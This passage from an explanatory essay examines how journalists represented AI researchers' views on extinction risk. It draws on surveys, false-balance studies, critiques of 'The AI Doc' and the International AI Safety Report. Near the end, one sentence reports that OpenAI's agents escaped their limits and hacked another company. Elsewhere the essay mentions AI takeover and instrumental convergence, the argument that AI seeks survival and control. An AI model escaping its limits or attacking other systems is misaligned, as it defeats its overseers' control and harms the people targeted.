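| Low risks, high benefits | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| High risks, low benefits | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Middling risks and benefits | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Low risks, low benefits | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The share of scientists expecting high risks and high benefits hardly changed between the two analyses, so it is probably fairly reliable. The share in the middle tripled, even though both analyses used the same answers. The boundaries between the five groups depend on the researchers' choices, so the groups are not good evidence that scientists naturally divide into five kinds.

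Bao sorted the scientists by whether they expected AI to worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties and replace workers. The benefits were a stronger economy, better health, greater national security and help in fighting terrorism. None of the risks was catastrophic, so a scientist who was certain that AI would never kill anyone could have been placed in a high-risk group for expecting mass unemployment. The 40.9% therefore can't be added to AI Impacts' evidence about extinction.

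Business Insider's story used the labels "afraid" of AI and "in favour" of it, but the largest group of scientists in this survey fits neither.

These scientists' expectations about AI were somewhat related to their politics. Those who expected high risks and low benefits were the most liberal group and followed political news more closely than those who expected the reverse. Conservatives tended to see lower risks and higher benefits, though the relationship was weak. Values probably matter more for questions about inequality and liberty than for questions about extinction, since LeCun and Yampolskiy both want to avoid extinction. Even the most optimistic scientists slightly disagreed, on average, that advancing AI quickly is more important than protecting society from its unknown risks, rating the statement 2.7 out of 5.

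### Who counts as an expert?

In February 2026, the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, polled its upcoming attendees. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and none was below 5%, which was the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. The question didn't mention AI, so the estimates include other causes, such as nuclear war.

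The table compares this result with estimates from other groups.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 unworried people, mostly superforecasters, after eight weeks of debate | Spring 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 1,321 published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% |
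| 11 worried specialists, after the same debate | Spring 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| 89 audience members at Harvard, before the talk | March 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment if AI companies go largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

Different dates and wording explain some of the range, but who was asked probably explains much more. The organizers of the eight-week debate recruited the two groups because they disagreed, and people usually go to a summit on existential security because they already think the danger is serious. The summit's organizers acknowledged this about their poll.

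A reporter could call most of these people experts. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey know how to build AI systems, the summit attendees have spent years thinking about how such systems could cause a disaster, and the superforecasters have shown that they can predict events, though usually events much nearer than 2100. Field quotes Yampolskiy's argument that AI researchers specialize in their own branches of the field, which does not make them experts on safety. That is a good reason to include safety researchers in a survey, but a weaker reason to rely on them alone, because people who consider a disaster impossible seldom make a career of preventing it.

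Even the summit attendees disagreed about priorities. They leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing a takeover by AI systems that escape human control, the danger Hinton talks about most. Nearly three-quarters wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Some had read memos arguing for that shift before they answered. Those who expected AGI after 2032 were the keenest to move resources away from preventing an AI takeover, while those who expected it sooner leaned toward spending more on it.

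Field's survey shows how much a headline result can depend on who is surveyed. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and the average response was 3.13 out of 5, a very slight lean toward calling catastrophic risks overstated. If safety researchers had made up half the sample and each group had answered as it did, the average would have been about 2.4, a clear lean in the opposite direction.

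## Did the coverage understate or overstate concern among researchers?

Much of the research on false balance is about climate news. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Its random sample of 636 news stories, drawn from 3,543, included 340 that dealt with whether people were causing the warming. Of those 340, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural changes alone could explain the warming. Another 35% included both views but emphasized the human contribution, and only 6% left out the view that the warming could be entirely natural.

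Boykoff and Boykoff could call the equal treatment biased only because they knew what most climate scientists thought. They relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body that summarizes climate research and had grown more confident that people were warming the planet. By that standard, the newspapers' coverage roughly matched the science in 1988 and 1989 but differed significantly from it in every year from 1990 to 2002.

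The blog Inkstain (2008) objected that the study confused what scientists had found with what governments ought to do. This doesn't affect the 53% figure, which comes from a measure of the findings alone. According to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*, a follow-up by Max Boykoff found that by 2005 and 2006 the newspapers' coverage no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

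### What a pair of quotations does to readers

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether two opposing comments can mislead people who already know how experts are divided. In three experiments, Americans recruited online saw how many critics had given a film good, mixed or bad reviews, then estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews.

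The excerpts made it harder for participants to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones, even though they knew how Koehler had chosen them. In the third experiment, participants who read the excerpts had to rate each one before estimating the film's score. They estimated an average of 84 for the acclaimed films, compared with 89 among those who saw only the counts. Both groups estimated about 54 for the mediocre films.

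In a fourth experiment, 393 people saw how a panel of leading economists had answered one of four questions. Nearly all the economists agreed on two of the questions. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two. On one of these, 38% agreed that raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from each side.

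The paired comments made people think there was much less agreement on questions where nearly all the economists agreed. Readers of the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On questions that divided the economists, the comments made hardly any difference. This suggests that a story with one expert from each side is most misleading when nearly all experts agree.

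Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) found a similar effect in three experiments on climate change. Participants who read a contrarian view thought scientists agreed less about climate change, even if they also read the consensus view. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. But the effect disappeared when participants then read a statement about what most experts believed.

When Northwestern University publicized the experiments, Rapp, who teaches there, told Witynski (2022) in *False balance in news coverage of climate change* that people who see two apparently equal sides may choose the more comforting one. In stories about AI, LeCun provides the comforting side. If Rapp is right, a story that gives equal space to Hinton and LeCun could leave readers less worried than an even split among experts would justify.

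### Why AI is a different case

Koehler cites studies in which about 97% of climate scientists agreed that people are warming the planet. AI researchers have no comparable consensus about catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 42% gave it a lower chance. That split is closer to the economists' division over the minimum wage than to their agreement about the carbon tax.

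Whether a story is falsely balanced also depends on the exact question. Giving Hinton and LeCun equal space is reasonable if the question is whether the chance of disaster is at least 5%, but misleading if it is whether any serious researchers are worried, because many are. It would also be misleading to give equal space to someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone, since only one researcher in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. "Is AI an existential threat?" could mean any of these, and reporters rarely specified which.

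The evidence also differs, because climate scientists can check their explanation against warming that has already happened, while AI researchers are forecasting what future machines will do. A participant in the online discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* argued that AI risk is not a field of study in the way climate science is. In this participant's view, technical AI researchers might be the best experts available but are still not good ones, because their job is to make progress on particular problems, not to forecast where the whole field is going.

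No one appears to have repeated Koehler's experiment with AI researchers' opinions. A related paper, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), describes two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed about beneficial AI indirectly increased support for AI research. This suggests that the public cares what scientists think about AI, but the experiments were not about its dangers.

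Two other studies looked at what people thought after hearing both sides, with different results. In an AI Impacts survey of about 570 people, those who read an argument for AI risk together with counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary. At the Harvard event where Soares argued that AI would kill everyone and Kestin raised objections, the audience became more worried. Kestin and Soares report that 96% of respondents agreed afterward that existential risk from AI should be a global priority. No comparison group heard only one speaker, so the effect of Kestin's objections is unknown. Neither study measured how much people thought experts agreed, which is what matters for false balance.

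### How much can three people tell you?

Suppose a reporter picks three AI researchers at random from a field in which a share *p* are worried. The first two will be worried and the third unworried with probability *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*). Any of the three could be the unworried one, so the probability that exactly two are worried is 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

| Share of the field that is worried | Chance that two of three are worried |
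|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 36% | 25% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 77% | 41% |
| 97% | 8% |

Among language researchers, 36% considered an AI catastrophe plausible, while 77% of Field's participants thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The questions were different, but the results are convenient examples of a group where worry is a minority view and one where it is a large majority view.

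A two-to-one split barely distinguishes between those two fields. If both were equally likely beforehand, the split raises the chance that 77% are worried to only 62%. It is better evidence against near unanimity in either direction. If 97% of AI researchers agreed about the danger, as climate scientists do about warming, three researchers chosen at random would rarely include someone like LeCun. If only 5% were worried, the three would almost never include two people like Hinton and Bengio.

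A larger sample would be much more informative. If 67 of 100 randomly chosen researchers were worried, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 57% to 76%. If two of three were worried, it would be about 9% to 99%.

The three laureates are not a random sample, so even that weak evidence is less reliable than it looks. They worked on the same approach to AI and have influenced one another for decades. They were also in the news partly because the "godfathers" of AI disagreed.

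A story with only Hinton and LeCun contains even less information about how many researchers are worried, because a reporter who looks for one person on each side will find them whether the share is 10% or 90%.

### Did one dissenter count for too much?

One criticism of the coverage is that it understated concern by presenting LeCun's view as offsetting those of many worried researchers. A writer called jai made the underlying argument on an effective altruism forum in 2023. LeCun had called it a "simple fact" that people terrified of AGI are rarely the ones who build AI models. In reply, jai listed people who do build them or lead companies that do, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All of them took the danger seriously, so jai concluded that nobody could still dismiss it as a fringe idea that real experts ignore.

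A few prominent examples are enough to disprove the claim that no real expert is worried. But neither a list of laureates and chief executives nor the stories that paired Hinton with LeCun can show what share of researchers are worried.

Hinton has complained that LeCun gives too much weight to his own opinion and too little to the opinions of other qualified experts. LeCun has claimed that most of those experts agree with him. On Twitter in 2023, he wrote that almost everyone thinks making superhuman AI safe is "eminently doable", and that almost no one believes doing it imperfectly would lead to doom.

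The AI Impacts survey supports LeCun's first point more than his second. Just over two-thirds of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones. But half of those asked about losing control of advanced AI gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. They may not have expected either outcome, but a 10% chance is serious enough that "almost no one" understates how many were concerned.

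Hinton's complaint could also apply to his own estimate. If both men gave more weight to other researchers' estimates, LeCun's would rise and Hinton's 10–20% would probably fall toward the median of 5%.

The survey also allows a rough test of whether pairing the two men understated concern. Hinton gives extinction at least a 10% chance and LeCun gives it far less, so half the people in the story put the risk at 10% or more. Between 38% and 51% of the surveyed researchers did the same, depending on the question. The pairing therefore roughly matched or slightly overstated the share of researchers who were as worried as Hinton, and slightly understated the share who gave a disaster at least a 5% chance.

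This was mostly luck, since reporters would have written the same story if opinion had been divided 90 to 10. The pairing also left out researchers with views in between, and gave readers little reason to suspect they existed. About 20% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5% but less than 10%, and many of those who put it below 5% still didn't consider the danger negligible.

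### Did the coverage exaggerate the danger?

The opposite charge is that journalists made a speculative fear look respectable by giving it equal time. Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* of this in the Techdirt article *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed the film, which follows Roher, an expectant father, as he asks prominent people whether AI will destroy the world.

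Weiss-Blatt's main example is that the film includes both the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She also complains that the most frightening predictions come first and that Roher seldom challenges them. She thinks viewers should have learned that Yudkowsky had written in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. She thinks they should also have learned that the Center for Humane Technology, the organization of another interviewee, Tristan Harris, had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included messaging about existential risk.

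She is right that viewers need this information to judge the interviewees. Some of her corrections also show why a film should not leave claims unchallenged. For instance, one interviewee says selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI, but American laws on consumer protection, discrimination and competition already apply to AI.

Her charge of false balance is weaker. Balance is false only when the evidence or expert opinion is overwhelmingly on one side, and she cites no survey of researchers to show that it is. Few AI researchers share Yudkowsky's near certainty about extinction, but concern about it is not rare. Calling him a writer of fan fiction also omits his more than two decades of work on AI risk, which is why the filmmakers interviewed him.

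The film also featured more than just one worried person and one unworried person. Weiss-Blatt's own list of interviewees includes optimists, heads of AI companies, and people such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who criticize AI's present harms. She doesn't give screen times, so her review can't show how much of the film each group received.

The charge of exaggeration fits some of the news from September 2026 better. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported five people's views on the probability of doom. Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20%, Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% and Hinton at 10% to 20%, while LeCun thought doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Four of the five gave estimates of 10% or higher, compared with at most about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, and none of the five gave a figure near the survey's median.

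Axios warned readers that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds, and quoted Hinton telling CNN that people who give such numbers are "really just making a wild guess". The warning was useful, but it doesn't correct for the choice of people to feature.

The team at University College London similarly charged that a few powerful voices draw too much attention to extreme threats. This is fair if it means that stories about the laureates exaggerated how much researchers worry about extinction, since only about 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But that figure doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is.

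### Did it hide other harms?

A third criticism is that the debate over extinction drew attention away from researchers who study how AI already affects people. Margaret Mitchell made this complaint about Hinton in the AP story that Fortune ran in May 2023. She was also upset that he had not spoken out when Google forced out Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models before they became widespread products. Google later forced out Mitchell too.

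Mitchell was complaining about harm AI had already done, so her view doesn't fall between Hinton's and LeCun's. Someone could agree with Hinton about extinction and also agree with Mitchell that he should have spoken up for Gebru. A reporter who used her only to balance Hinton would make her sound as if she thought AI was safe. The same AP story noted that Bengio had worried for years about jobs, automated weapons and biased data, concerns that later stories about the laureates usually left out.

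Some of Mitchell's allies go further and argue that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a comparison group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

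The headlines about catastrophe led people to rate AI's ability to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines seemed to lower the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of 10, but the larger third experiment showed no such drop.

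This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers forget about bias or job losses, but it can't rule out an effect from years of coverage. It is also only a partial reply to Mitchell, because newspaper space and Senate hearing time are limited, as Kyunghyun Cho complained. Reporters and senators could call fewer people who study discrimination even if readers stayed just as worried about it.

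Across AI coverage overall, however, reporters wrote far more about present harms than about extinction. In the 27-country study, extinction appeared in only about 7% of the articles on AI's harms. The charge is therefore fair for the stories about the laureates but not for AI coverage overall.

### Should reporters count experts or weigh them?

A survey gives Hinton's answer the same weight as that of a student with one published paper. Some people think the best scientists, or those who have studied the danger most closely, should count for more.

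Researchers can poll eminent scientists as a separate group instead of relying on two or three of them. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce the letter they sent to the 100 most cited people in AI before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. They warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied, and asked even those who thought the exercise futile to take part. A new poll of this kind would show whether Hinton's or LeCun's view is more typical of leading scientists. But the skill that makes a scientist highly cited may not help much in forecasting how future machines will affect society.

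The case for giving more weight to people who have studied AI risk is stronger. Only about a fifth of the participants in Field's survey knew the term "instrumental convergence", the argument that machines with almost any goal will seek survival and control. A survey of all AI researchers therefore includes many people who have probably not considered the main arguments in detail. Surveying more of them doesn't fix this, because averaging cancels out individual errors but not an error that most respondents share. However, many specialists took up the subject because they were already worried, so giving their opinions extra weight would bias the result toward concern.

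Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, to show why specialists matter. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets warned that it was too cold to launch, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed, and Price acknowledges that nobody has comparable experience with a superintelligent machine, because none exists yet.

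Price also argues that although the AI debate has "major figures on both sides", the two sides do not need equally strong evidence, because wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be far worse than wrongly investigating one. He suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk. Even a one in a hundred chance that Hinton's low figure of 10% is right would alone make the risk of extinction 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times that limit. To meet the aviation standard, LeCun would have to believe there was less than one chance in a million that Hinton was right.

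Price's argument is a good reason for governments to investigate the danger even if most researchers side with LeCun. It is a weaker reason for any particular policy, because slowing AI down could also lead to deaths, for example by delaying medical treatments. It also doesn't show whether the coverage represented researchers' opinions accurately. The argument would be just as strong if only one researcher in ten were worried, but a newspaper that reported the field as evenly divided would then be wrong.

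Reporters can describe both what researchers in general think and what specialists think, as long as they make clear who is in each group. Readers can then decide how much to trust the specialists.

### What reporters could use instead

A reporter could summarize the AI Impacts survey fairly in a few sentences. In late 2023, about 2,700 published AI researchers estimated how human-level machines would affect humanity in the long run. More than half put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or higher, and more than a third put it at 10% or higher. Most still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Only 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey responded, and their answers were guesses.

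This summary is a version of what journalism scholars call weight-of-evidence reporting, which presents conflicting views but also explains where most experts stand. The University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* says the BBC has adopted this approach.

Giving readers figures on expert opinion may not be enough on its own. Imundo and Rapp found that a statement about expert opinion removed the effect of contrarian claims, but Koehler's participants were misled even when they saw exact figures. He suggests testing whether it helps to show comments in proportion to how common each view is. For the AI Impacts question about long-run effects, that would mean quoting five researchers, who could include Hinton and LeCun: two who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, one who put it between 5% and 10%, and two who put it at 10% or more.

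Reporters looking for other sources could start with the specialists on the Delphi panel, well over 100 of whom are named as co-authors of the paper. When Saeri and colleagues asked the panel to assume that governments and companies took practical precautions, panelists still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These included environmental harm and inequality, which the laureates rarely argue about.

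The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC's reports. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A later draft went to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, as well as to senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers then decided which comments to accept.

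Bengio chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for its contents. Hinton is a senior adviser, while LeCun is not listed among the contributors. But some contributors disagree with Hinton. The senior advisers also include Thomas Dietterich, who objected to the AI Impacts survey's questions, and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the project's writers, have argued that AI is a normal technology. Meta, which LeCun had left a few months earlier, was among the companies that reviewed the contents.

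Bengio and colleagues deal with disagreement mainly by describing a range of possibilities. They consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. They also distinguish risks that are already causing documented harm from those that are more uncertain but could be severe. They report that research is divided about how far automation of jobs will go, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Axios reported in February 2026 that they had concluded the AI systems then available were not capable of causing a loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their limits and hacked another company.

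The International AI Safety Report is more useful to readers than a quarrel between two people because it explains what the experts are uncertain about. However, it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or the governments that supported it. Reporters can cite it for the state of the evidence, but not as proof that 100 experts agree with every conclusion.

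It is also less helpful than the 2025 edition on Mitchell's concerns. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to risks from the most advanced systems. They no longer cover bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, which they leave to other bodies such as a new United Nations scientific panel, but they still discuss jobs, fraud and sexual images made without consent.

Reporters who quoted Bengio on the danger of AI and then cited the Safety Report, which he chaired, as independent support would be counting him twice.
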